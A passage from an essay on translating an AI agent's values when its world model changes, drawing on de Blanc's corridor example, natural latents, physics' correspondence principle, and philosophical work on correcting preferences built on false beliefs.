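Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right. In the new model, it reaches new cell 3. To simulate this move in the old model, the agent's position is first translated by φ into old cell 2. Moving right from there leads to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ translates into new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and into new cell 3 with probability only 0.283. The simulated move usually goes too far because the old model has one inner cell too few, which makes its steps too long.

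De Blanc's observation that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. If the agent starts in new cell 3, the round trip returns new cell 3 with probability only 0.276, less than new cell 2 (0.360) or new cell 4 (0.355). No pair of maps could recover all five cells with certainty, because the translation passes through a model with only four cells. The five recovery probabilities can add up to at most 4, and here they add up to about 3.7.

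De Blanc's table for the round trip from the old model also contains an error. It gives a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 comes back as old cell 1, which makes that column add up to 1.136 instead of 1. Multiplying the two maps above gives 0.001, which corrects the total. The error does not affect φ or the translation.

Since φ is stochastic, the pullback gives each new cell the average utility of its old counterparts, weighted by their probabilities. De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end, so its old utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1). The pullback is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent now wants to stand at the new right end. This is the natural answer, but it's an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached that end.

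Suppose the agent wants to stand in old cell 2, perhaps because it believes there is a power socket there. Its old utilities are (0, 1, 0, 0), and the pullback is (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The new middle cell gets about half the value of new cell 2 because the structure of the corridor doesn't determine whether the middle cell is old cell 2 or old cell 3. It doesn't mean that the agent would be half satisfied there.

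Whether this translation passes the ordering test depends on how the tester chooses the counterparts. If she matches the four old cells with new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, each of which φ maps to its old counterpart with certainty, the values are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the translation passes. If she uses φ⁻¹ instead, each old cell corresponds to a lottery over new cells, and the average values are about 0, 0.851, 0.142 and 0. Old cell 3 now ranks above the two end cells, although the agent used to be indifferent between all three, so the translation fails, even though both maps came from the same run of the algorithm. A pullback is certain to pass only when the map is exact.

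### When two states behave alike

A method that uses only structure can't find a value that depends on something structure leaves out. Suppose a woman has a perfect duplicate of her wedding ring. She prefers to wear the original and keep the duplicate in a drawer. Her old model has one state for this arrangement and another for the reverse, but both states give the same observations, and every action has matching effects in both.

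Swapping these two states throughout the old model leaves its matrices unchanged, so every term in de Blanc's formula stays the same. For any map the algorithm finds, the map with the two states swapped therefore scores equally well. If the new model also has separate states for the two arrangements, one map makes the wearer prefer the original and the other makes her prefer the duplicate. Each pullback passes the ordering test under its own map, and the algorithm's random starting values alone may determine which one it chooses.

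Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading of Newman's argument that fits this case well. On this reading, knowledge of structure covers how objects are related, so it is far from trivial, but it doesn't cover which object is which.

Letting a map relabel actions creates more of these symmetries. Ravindran and Barto consider a grid in which two cells, A and B, are mirror images. Going east from A brings the agent one step closer to the goal, as does going north from B. Their method merges the cells, which makes planning easier and does no harm if the agent cares only about reaching the goal. But if the agent likes the view from A, a map based only on movement would lose that preference. De Blanc avoided this problem in the corridor by keeping the meanings of "left", "right" and the observations fixed. If the ends had looked alike and the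 algorithm could have swapped left and right, the mirror-image map would have fitted equally well, and the agent might have walked to the wrong end.

The wearer could settle the question of the rings by their history, because only one of them was at her wedding. That history is information about a particular object and event, which the pattern of transitions and observations doesn't include. Bueno and Meier answer Newman similarly. They accept the formal argument but say that scientific theories are never purely structural. A theory is also about certain kinds of things, such as particles, genes or markets, and finding things of that kind with the right structure is no longer trivial. They build on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of founded relations, which are physical relations that people can experience.

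### Finding objects through the evidence for them

Labelled examples are one way to add this kind of information. Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The engineer could collect photographs that people have labelled "coin in the jar" and use the new model to infer what caused them. The particle arrangements that explain the photographs would be her candidate counterparts. She could repeat this after every change of model, because the photographs would keep their labels.

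The engineer can do this only if she can find causes inside the new model. AIXI, for example, considers every program that could predict its inputs, and such a program may contain nothing she could recognise as a coin or even a cause. The Arbital article suggests a more restricted kind of model, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which describes the world as variables that influence one another over time. She can trace the cause of a photograph in such a network.

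Even then, every photograph has many causes, including the coin, the light that bounced off it, the camera and the person who took the picture. The engineer can narrow these down by varying the camera and the lighting and by adding photographs of jars without coins, but she can't separate causes that always occurred together in her examples. For example, if every coin she photographed was copper, the photographs won't show whether a steel coin counts.

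She could also search the new model for something that fits a description. Arbital describes carbon as a thing made of six particles of one kind, near six of another and six of a third, and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. A program could look for anything that fits this description each time the model changed. The description has to be detailed enough to exclude silicon, whose atoms can bond in the same tetrahedral pattern. Without the particle counts, it would match silicon crystals as well as diamonds.

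When several candidates remain, Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than maximising a mixture of the candidates. The agent then has to find its programmers in the new model, where it may have the same trouble as with diamonds. A commenter on the Arbital article replies that the agent can relearn what a programmer is by whatever method it used the first time. This seems right for an agent that learned from examples, but not for one whose builders defined a programmer in terms of carbon atoms.

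### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be sure that someone with a different model will be able to express one of its concepts. Their answer concerns *latent variables*, which are quantities a model uses to explain observations. Take two observations, such as detailed measurements of two separate chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A *natural latent* has to meet two conditions:

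- **Mediation:** once you know the latent variable, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. The chunks have the same temperature, so you can estimate it from either one. Once you know it, learning the positions and speeds of the particles in one chunk gives you almost no information about those in the other.

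Suppose the old model has a natural latent, the new model makes the same predictions about the two observations, and the new model's own variables meet the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the new variables then determine the old latent. In the exact case, redundancy lets the engineer calculate the old latent from either observation, and the two results always agree. But once she knows the values of the new model's variables, the two observations are independent, so the results she calculates from them are too. Independent results can be certain to agree only if neither can vary, so each setting of the new variables must fix a single value of the old latent.

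This lets the engineer map any state of the new model to a value of the old latent. She predicts one of the observations from the state and calculates the latent from it. If the old utility function depends only on that latent, she can then use the pullback.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no weaker condition gives the same guarantee for every possible new model. The new model could use either observation as its latent variable, which trivially meets the mediation condition. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, each observation must determine the old latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

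For the robot, the two observations might be a camera image of the jar and the jar's weight. If either one alone is enough to tell whether the coin is inside, the coin's location meets the redundancy condition. Both models can predict these observations, even if they disagree about other things, such as how magnets work. Mediation is harder to satisfy. If the jar may also contain buttons, they would affect both the image and the weight, so the engineer would need a variable that describes everything in the jar.

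The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

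Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A low average can therefore include cases where the map is no better than a guess. If the agent's most important choices involve those cases, the average offers little reassurance.

Natural latents also do not always exist. No single observation reveals which wedding ring is the original, so that difference fails the redundancy condition. The theorem is most useful for quantities that leave plenty of evidence, such as the number of coins in a jar, and does not help with values that depend on hidden differences.

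### Doing without a map

An agent like AIXI, whose utility depends only on its inputs, doesn't need a map between its old and new models. It can keep its old utility function and pass the ordering test trivially, though it may prefer pictures of diamonds to real diamonds. This works only while its sensors stay the same, and de Blanc leaves open what should happen when someone replaces them. A robot with a new camera would need a map from the new images to the old ones.

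The robot could also keep its old model just to evaluate results. The new model would predict what the robot will see after each action, the old model would interpret those images as coins and jars, and the old utility function would score them. Nobody would have to match particles with coins. However, the robot could not use what it has learned when it evaluates results. If the new model identifies a shiny disc as a hologram but the old model classifies it as a coin, the robot will keep collecting holograms. The old model may also explain unfamiliar images in bizarre ways, as the diamond agent's did when the agent concluded that its world was a simulation inside an enormous computer.

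On the blog srconstantin, Sarah Constantin describes an agent that judges a change in its concepts by using its present model to predict what it would do after the change, and its present values to rate the results. The engineer could test translations the same way. She would use the old model to predict what the robot would do if it ran on Translation B, and would find that it lets coins roll into the drain. She would need to match the robot's actions between the models, but not every state. But she would be relying on the predictions of a model she is replacing because it is less accurate. The old model probably predicts well enough for coins, jars and drains, but the method is least reliable in the situations where the new model differs most.

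An agent might avoid much of the problem by keeping the old concepts as one level of a larger model. Arbital gives the example of an aeroplane, which an engineer can think of as wings when she studies flight and as atoms when she studies chemistry. If the robot added particles to its model but kept coins and jars, the links between the levels would provide the map. Scientists call such links between theories bridge laws. According to the Arbital article, there was no known proposal for how to reason about probabilities across such levels, even with unlimited computing power, although people do something like it every day.

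## What physics shows about keeping old results when theories change

Physicists have changed their world model several times, and have usually expected a new theory to reproduce what the old one got right. Engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges, although relativity and quantum mechanics have replaced them as an account of the world. Strassler (2012), a physicist, compares Einstein's revolution to tearing off a building's roof and facade, keeping the beams and columns, and making the building much larger. People had already built working machines with Newton's equations, and Einstein's equations would have contradicted how those machines behaved if they had not contained Newton's as a special case.

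The ordering test applies a similar requirement to preferences. Physics can help a tester decide which old cases a translation has to match, and how closely.

### The correspondence principle

Physicists often call this requirement the *correspondence principle*, a name that comes from Niels Bohr, who used it for something narrower. In his 1913 model of the atom, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the atom emits light when the electron jumps to a lower orbit. In classical physics, an orbiting electron emits light at the frequency of its orbit and at multiples of that frequency.

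The two theories disagree badly about small orbits, but the disagreement shrinks as the orbits get larger. In hydrogen, the frequency of the light from a jump between neighbouring orbits is proportional to 1/(*n* − 1)² − 1/*n*², while the orbital frequency in the starting orbit is proportional to 2/*n*³. A jump from orbit 2 to orbit 1 gives light at three times the orbital frequency. For a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99, the two frequencies differ by about 1.5%.

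Historians disagree about which relation between the theories Bohr had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, one candidate is this agreement of frequencies, and another is a rule about which jumps can happen, which also holds for small orbits. Scholars agree that Bohr did not mean a general requirement to recover classical physics. When a colleague suggested that reading, Bohr protested that such a requirement was too obvious to count as a principle. But Max Born's 1933 textbook defined the principle that way, as did many later physicists.

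In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post proposed a version of the correspondence principle for all of science. An acceptable new theory should explain its predecessor's success by turning into it under the conditions where the old theory "has been well confirmed by tests". The new theory need not agree with the old one about situations that nobody had tested, or where the old theory had failed. Post found one counterexample, quantum mechanics, which he thought did not fully reduce to classical mechanics. He saw this as a fault in quantum mechanics rather than in his principle. The philosopher Hans Radder thinks the principle does hold in this case.

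### Deriving the old theory from the new one

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave a stricter account of how an old theory can survive. On his view, an old theory *reduces* to a new one if the old laws follow logically from the new ones. If the old theory uses terms that the new one lacks, the derivation also needs bridge laws, such as one that links the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

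Nagel held that bridge laws are scientific hypotheses, which evidence can support or refute. The engineer's map from particle arrangements to coins and jars is also such a hypothesis, since she can be wrong about which arrangements are coins regardless of the robot's preferences.

Exact derivations are rare, even in Nagel's own examples. Galileo's law gives a falling body near the ground a constant acceleration, but Newton's theory makes the acceleration depend on the distance from the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of 100 metres it changes by about 0.003%. Galileo could not have noticed so small a change, but it means the two theories contradict each other, so Galileo's law cannot strictly follow from Newton's. Kenneth Schaffner suggested in 1967 that scientists actually derive a corrected version of the old theory. The corrected version must be close to the original and must show why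 the original worked and where it went wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains the philosopher Thomas Nickles's 1973 argument that people use "reduction" for two different things. Nagel's kind typically connects two levels of description, such as the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules. The other kind connects a theory to its successor. Physicists recover the old theory by applying a limit or an approximation to the new one, such as assuming speeds far below that of light. They then say that the new theory reduces to the old one, while philosophers say the reverse.

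When the robot learns that coins consist of particles, it gets a finer description of the same coins. Its old beliefs about where they are can all remain true, so the engineer has no obvious reason to let any of its preferences about them change. But when Einstein's theory replaces Newton's, some of the old answers are false, and anyone using the ordering test has to decide whether preferences that depended on those answers should survive.

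### Can anyone prove that old results must survive?

Writers on LessWrong often call the general requirement *Egan's law*, after the science fiction writer Greg Egan, who wrote that "it all adds up to normality". In *Egan's Theorem*, John Wentworth asked whether one could prove that if an old model captured a real pattern in the data, any good new model must contain some matching structure.

Wentworth proved two results about what a new model keeps from an old one. The simpler one, in *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, starts with a company that sells an average of 40 green, 20 red and 10 blue widgets a day. One analyst builds a model that matches these averages and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Another does the same with different averages and gets better predictions. Wentworth showed that either the second model already implies the first one's averages,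 or adding them would improve its predictions further. The best model therefore keeps every correct average. Wentworth admits that this is close to trivial, because the proof assumes that the averages are exactly right.

His other result, *A Correspondence Theorem* (2020), reveals more about the inside of a model. Suppose physicists calculate the strength of gravity from two separate sets of measurements, and the answers always match. Any later theory that explains the match must contain something that determines the number. The result is an early form of the theorem about natural latents and has a similar weakness. Most pairs of variables do not meet its condition, although combining many measurements can produce quantities that do. It also assumes that the modeller knows the true probabilities of the observations.

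Both theorems concern models that have to fit the same data. Applying the idea to values needs a separate argument, because a utility function does not have to fit any data.

### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* starts from an old rule in astronomy called "saving the phenomena". A theory that puts the Sun at the centre still has to explain why people on Earth see it rise each morning. The article applies the same idea to values, so someone who prefers a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is.

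In the full version of the example, people value warmth itself and not only the feeling of it, much as they want their friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Nobody gets a warm feeling from picturing particles bumping into each other, so some people conclude that real heat never existed and that they have lost something they cared about.

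Arbital's answer is that the heat is still there in the warm water, and people now know what it is made of. The missing feeling is unsurprising, because human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, not one learned from physics. In this context, "There is no such thing as heat" expresses the value judgement that heat could matter only if it were a basic ingredient of the universe. The statement sounds like a scientific finding, but physics does not support that judgement.

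If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y replaces X in the utility function. Other considerations can override this default, for instance if people had lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fire. Arbital suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. Someone who grew up knowing that heat is moving particles would probably still like warm things.

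The Arbital article acknowledges that discarding the value would also be consistent. Neither an agent that has stopped caring about heat nor one that values disordered kinetic energy sees a reason to change. The article's argument is meant for a confused person who still likes warmth and has not decided what to do about it, and it relies on her sense that it would be foolish to end up caring about nothing just because everything has parts.

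This appeal is persuasive for heat because the same things are warm as before, and they are just as warm. It is harder to apply when a new theory also changes how much of the valued thing each situation contains.

### An agent that wants kinetic energy

Suppose an agent wants as much total kinetic energy as possible. In Newton's physics, a mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². In special relativity it has (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and

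γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The agent can have either one unit mass moving very fast or two unit masses moving more slowly. Measuring energy in units of *mc*² gives these totals:

| Option | Newton | Relativity |
|---|---|---|
| One mass at 0.8*c* | 0.320 | 0.667 |
| Two masses at 0.57*c* | 0.325 | 0.434 |
| One mass at 0.08*c* | 0.00320 | 0.00322 |
| Two masses at 0.057*c* | 0.00325 | 0.00326 |

At the high speeds, the agent used to prefer the two masses and now prefers the single one. If the tester includes these cases, the relativistic formula fails the ordering test. At a tenth of those speeds, the agent still prefers the two masses, so the formula passes.

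For a unit mass, with speeds measured as fractions of *c*, relativistic kinetic energy is ½*v*² + ⅜*v*⁴ plus smaller terms. Newton's formula has only the first term. The other terms add about 0.5% to Newton's value at 0.08*c* and more than double it at 0.8*c*.

The tester can't simply leave out high speeds, because the order can change while the old numbers are still nearly right. If she gradually scales both speeds up from the lower pair, the ranking flips when the single mass reaches about 0.2*c*. Newton's formula is only 3% too low at that speed, but the two options were only 1.5% apart.

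Ties are even harder to preserve. In Newton's physics, one mass moving at any speed has exactly as much kinetic energy as two identical masses moving at 1/√2 (about 0.707) times that speed. In relativity, the single mass always has slightly more, even at walking pace. A test that requires ties exactly where the old function had them would therefore fail at every speed.

The tester can allow for this by requiring the old order only where the gap between two cases is larger than the sum of the old theory's errors about them. The slow options in the table differ by about 0.00005 under Newton's theory, and the errors add up to about 0.00002, so their order must stay the same. The fast options differ by 0.005, and the errors are many times larger than that gap, so their order may change.

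The test cannot include every case that the old model could represent, because the new model may have no matching state. For example, Newton's physics allows a mass to move at twice the speed of light, but relativity does not.

### Which old cases should count

The agent could also keep ½*mv*² as its utility function after it accepts relativity, since masses and speeds exist in both theories. This translation matches the old ranking at every speed below that of light, so it scores higher than the relativistic formula on a test that covers all those cases.

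But under relativity, ½*mv*² no longer measures how much heat a mass would release if it hit a wall. If the agent wanted kinetic energy for the heat, its old preference for the two fast masses came from a wrong calculation, and a good translation should drop it. If the agent cared about the formula for its own sake, relativity gives it no reason to change its preferences about fast masses.

So the tester should leave out any case the agent ranked by relying on a theory that was wrong about it, and keep cases where the ranking did not depend on the theory. For example, the spare-change robot's preference for the jar over the drain does not depend on how accurate its physics was at high speeds.

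She also cannot find the boundary by comparing the two sets of equations alone. The philosopher Joshua Rosaler argues that whether one theory reduces to another depends partly on where each successfully describes real systems, and that physicists usually have to establish this for one kind of system at a time.

In the discussion under *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, Wentworth suggests that if a new model recommends a different action from the old one, the old model should have predicted less well than the new one somewhere. An engineer could look for the old model's mistake in each pair that fails the ordering test. If she finds none, the translation is probably at fault.

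### When a word changes its meaning

Some philosophers doubt that old results survive at all, even at low speeds. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that the laws physicists recover from relativity are not really Newton's, because the words in them have changed meaning. For example, mass is conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's.

Paul Feyerabend argued in the same year that a new general theory replaces the whole ontology of the old one. Two such theories may account for the same observations even though their concepts have no logical connection. Pärnpuu applies this to agents and considers it the hardest kind of ontological crisis. Neither bridge laws nor more data will solve it, so the agent would need to understand both theories.

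Suppose an agent wants as much mass as possible. Two lumps of one unit each fly towards each other at 0.8*c*, collide and stick together. In Newton's physics, their total mass is 2 before and after. In relativity, two quantities could replace Newtonian mass. *Rest mass* does not depend on speed, but the separate lumps' rest masses add up to 2, while the combined lump has a rest mass of 3.33. Total *relativistic mass*, which is γ times the rest mass for each lump, is 3.33 before and after, but relativistic mass grows with speed.

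Neither successor passes the ordering test at these speeds. The old agent did not care whether the lumps collided, but an agent that adds up rest masses would prefer a collision. The old agent also preferred 1.5 units at rest to one unit at 0.8*c*. An agent that values relativistic mass would reverse this preference, because it counts the fast lump as 1.67 units.

At a tenth of the speed, the difference almost disappears. The collision raises the total rest mass by only 0.3%, and the moving lump has a relativistic mass of 1.003, well below 1.5. Kuhn may be right that "mass" has changed its meaning, but an agent that handles slow objects can rank them in nearly the same way under either meaning. It can also identify the lumps by sight, without first settling what mass is. Yang (2021), in an article on Kuhn's examples from relativity, goes further, arguing that the change in "mass" does not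 support Kuhn's view of scientific change.

### When the valued thing does not exist

Unlike heat, some of the things in old theories turned out not to exist. The philosopher Larry Laudan collected examples of successful theories about such things, including phlogiston, which burning materials supposedly released, and the ether, which supposedly carried light. He concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that the things it describes are real. An agent that valued phlogiston could not follow Arbital's default, because phlogiston has no parts to inherit its value.

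John Worrall replied in 1989 with *structural realism*, the view that what survives a change of theory is mainly its structure. His main example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, comes from theories of light. Augustin Fresnel thought of light as vibrations in a solid, elastic ether, which James Clerk Maxwell later replaced with the electromagnetic field. Fresnel's picture of how light worked was wrong, but the form of his equations carried over almost unchanged. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld had to modify Fresnel's laws of reflection to derive them from Maxwell's theory.

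An ordering is a kind of structure, so it too can survive when a new theory drops the concepts it was based on. An agent that wanted strong vibrations in the ether can keep its old order by ranking light waves by the strength of their electromagnetic fields. Even the phlogiston agent can keep its preference for charcoal, which it thought was full of phlogiston, over ash, which it thought had none. It can rank materials by how much oxygen they can still take up when they burn, which also puts charcoal above ash.

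Both translations pass, but the second may not preserve what the agent valued. The capacity to take up oxygen is a good replacement for phlogiston if the agent wanted fuel for fires. If it valued the substance itself, it still ranks charcoal and ash as before, but its original reason for that ranking is gone.

### What could confirm a preference

Under Post's principle, a new theory should keep the old theory's results that tests had confirmed. Astronomers, for example, can check a predicted eclipse by looking at the sky. To apply the principle to values, a tester needs a similar way to confirm a preference.

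Experience might provide a way to check values. Someone who has lived through warm and cold summers and still prefers the warm ones has better support for her preference than someone guessing about life on another planet. But she judges the summers by the same values she is supposed to be checking. The robot's experience doesn't confirm its values at all, because its utility function gives a coin in the jar a value of 10 however often the robot puts one there.

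The reaction of a robot's owner is more like an observation, because the robot's utility function does not determine it. The owner may be satisfied when the robot collects coins from the floor, or object when it empties a guest's purse. For a machine built to serve someone, the cases its users have checked and approved are therefore the closest thing to a confirmed domain.

Observations involve interpretation. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Adding up to normality* points out that a straight stick looks bent in water, so a new theory can overturn even a report that begins "I observed that", and doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between observation and theory. A tester will probably find it at least as hard to separate what a person values from what she believes about it.

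The analogy between physics and values is weakest when the old results do not survive. Observations will show if a new theory of the planets gets the eclipses wrong, but no observation will contradict a translation that drops an old preference. This is why Arbital acknowledges that an agent can consistently stop caring about heat.

Wentworth made a similar distinction when a commenter asked whether his theorem also preserves practical conclusions, such as that we should still prevent suffering if many-worlds quantum mechanics is true. He replied that if the old model correctly identified the best action for reaching a goal, the new model should identify the same one. Whether something that was morally right stays right depends on what one assumes about morality. LessWrong's *Egan's law* likewise applies only a weaker form of the principle to ethics.

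If experience has shown that a hooked wire works, physics therefore gives good support for keeping the robot's belief that the wire is the best way to get a coin out from under the sofa. It doesn't directly support continuing to want the coin. The reason to keep wanting it comes from the owner, who bought the robot to collect change and still wants it collected after learning about particles.

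## Old preferences that rested on factual mistakes

A correct translation should drop a preference that came only from a mistake, as with the agent that wanted kinetic energy for its heat. The tester therefore needs a way to identify such preferences.

### The hospital beds in Panama

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants from climbing into them. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors did not know how the disease spread, so they did not realize they were helping to spread it. The Americans eradicated yellow fever there once people understood the connection between mosquitoes and the disease.

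Suppose the doctors gave a utility of 1 to a patient who stays well and has no ants in the bed, 0.9 to one who stays well but has ants, and 0 to one who catches the fever. They thought the chance of fever was 10% with or without the bowls. In fact it was 30% with them. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Believed chance of fever | Expected utility | True chance of fever | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
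| Bowls of water | 10% | 0.90 | 30% | 0.70 |
| No bowls | 10% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.81 |

Doctors who learn the truth should remove the bowls. They still want the same things just as much, so a correct translation should keep their ranking of the three outcomes and reverse their ranking of the two acts. Karni and Vierø's own theory likewise assumes that discovering a link between an act and an outcome does not change how people rank lotteries over outcomes.

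A false belief does not always make a preference wrong. If the true chance of fever with the bowls had been 15%, the bowls would still have been the better choice, by 0.85 to 0.81. They become the worse choice only if that chance is above 19%.

An engineer could make a translation keep the doctors' preference for the bowls, but only by changing what the doctors want. If she lowered the value of a healthy patient with ants from 0.9 to 0.7, the bowls would win again, by 0.70 to 0.63. This translation passes the test on order because it ranks the three outcomes as before, but it fails the lottery test. The doctors used to accept at most a 10% chance of fever to rid a healthy patient of ants, and now they would accept up to 30%.

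### Petrol and gin

People do not usually separate their preferences about outcomes from their preferences about acts, so the tester has to work out what each preference is about. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin when it actually contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drinks it, his desire and belief still explain why, and he is acting rationally given what he believes.

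Williams describes the man's desire in two ways. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he has that desire only because of his false belief. If he wants to drink gin, the desire itself is fine, and he is wrong only about how to satisfy it. Either way he has no reason to drink from the bottle, but the difference matters for a translation, which should keep his desire for gin and drop his preference for the bottle.

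### Replaying past behaviour

Some agents cannot tell the tester what they wanted or believed. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent in an ontological crisis could work out its values from its own past behaviour. He imagined an agent that collects diamonds and believes something like ancient Greek science. When it learns quantum physics, it no longer knows what a diamond is. It then replays its past actions and looks for a utility function on quantum states that could explain them, which is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Armstrong thought this method would at least lead the agent to behave similarly in similar circumstances.

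The Panama doctors show how this could go wrong. Given the true infection rates, they appear to have repeatedly chosen a 30% chance of yellow fever over a 10% chance. If we assume that they chose well, we will conclude that they hated ants much more than they did, or did not much mind yellow fever. Assuming that people make random mistakes does not easily explain why the doctors kept making the same one.

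A commenter objected that Armstrong's proposal moves the mapping problem into the model of the agent's behaviour. To explain such regular errors, that model probably has to describe the agent's old world model and how its old goals relate to its new ones. This is easy for the doctors because "ill" and "well" mean the same in both world models. Once the method includes their belief that the bowls had no effect on fever, their original utilities explain what they did. But the diamond collector would still have to know which quantum states correspond to its old diamonds, which is what it was replaying its behaviour to find out.

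Behaviour is also poor evidence for separating values from mistakes, even without a change of model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes any biases. They proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour if paired with the right planner, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

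For example, all of these explanations fit the doctors' use of the bowls:

- They want nothing at all and put out the bowls by reflex.
- They enjoy putting out bowls of water for its own sake.
- They hate putting out bowls and always do whatever they hate most.
- They want their patients to be ill or covered in ants, but get every decision backwards.

Watching the doctors for longer would not rule these out, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything they will do.

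Armstrong and Mindermann found that we can't reject the strange explanations by preferring the simplest one, at least if we measure simplicity by the length of a program in a reasonable programming language. A short program can turn a full description of someone's behaviour into any of the first three explanations, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last one is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sensible one's goals and planning. The sensible explanation must also include many details about how people go wrong. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones.

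Yet people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

An engineer who can read the spare-change robot's code can do without such assumptions, because the utility function and the world model are separate parts of the program. Someone testing a translation of human values needs some, but fairly modest ones may be enough. If she assumes that people usually say what they believe, she can ask the doctors whether the bowls affect the risk of fever.

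She could also use bets. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, which assumes that people prefer more money to less. She could let a doctor choose between a small prize if a patient with bowls catches the fever and the same prize if a patient without bowls does. If he does not care which bet he gets, he presumably thinks the risks are equal. If the hospital's records show that they are not, Kőszegi and Rabin would call this a "revealed mistake in beliefs" and calculate what he would have chosen with correct beliefs.

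### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers use a similar correction to define what is good for a person. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of all his options. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) calls such views full information accounts and lists Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and many others as later supporters.

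Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) includes the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who can drink either milk or water. According to the blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), water would make Lonnie feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes or wants. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) summarises Railton's view as the claim that something is good for me if a fully informed version of me, considering my situation, would want me to want it.

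A fully informed version of a person acts as her adviser because their needs differ. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know.

Full information can do more than correct mistakes about consequences. The philosopher David Lewis thought people should also vividly imagine what an option would be like. Sobel gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. A theory of what is good for him should probably take this into account. But a translation that gave him a love of pineapple would add a preference he didn't have rather than keep one he did.

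A commenter on crazy88's post suggests a narrower method, using the example of a person about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The method is to separate the person's values from his beliefs, replace his beliefs with a better world model, and work out the decision again. He still wants water, so he leaves the glass alone. The table above corrects the doctors' choice in the same way. The commenter admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, which would make values and beliefs difficult to separate.

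### Objections to informed preferences

David Enoch asks why someone who thinks values come from our desires should correct those desires. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to show a time that does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we let her clean her palate between flavours, without assuming there is a correct favourite.

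With the ordering test, the tester can give Enoch a simpler answer. The doctors chose the bowls because they wanted their patients healthy and free of ants. Correcting their belief about fever helps them get what they already wanted, so the tester does not have to assume they should have wanted anything else.

crazy88's post sets out four other objections, which Sobel made in 1994, to relying on a fully informed adviser. An informed version of you at thirty might disagree with one at sixty. You may have to live some lives before you can judge them, and living one could make you unable to judge another fairly. An adviser who lived them all, with her memory wiped after each, might judge a life differently once all the memories returned, or the process might drive her mad. She might also be so used to perfection that she thinks an ordinary person would be better off dead.

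Connie Rosati's criticism is more directly relevant to the test. Norlin's (1995) review of her work describes her example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this makes them feel, the woman's adviser needs empathy that the woman may lack. But that empathy makes the adviser care about different things, so the woman may have no reason to care about the adviser's advice. Rosati also doubts that anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity and still have enough personality of their own to prefer one. Norlin points out that these arguments apply only to theories that require complete information, and not to a theory based on what a person is capable of knowing.

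These are good reasons not to use a fully informed adviser to decide which old preferences a translation should keep. They do not apply to the Panama case, because the doctors needed only one fact about mosquitoes and could learn it without becoming different people.

### Inconsistent choices without a false belief

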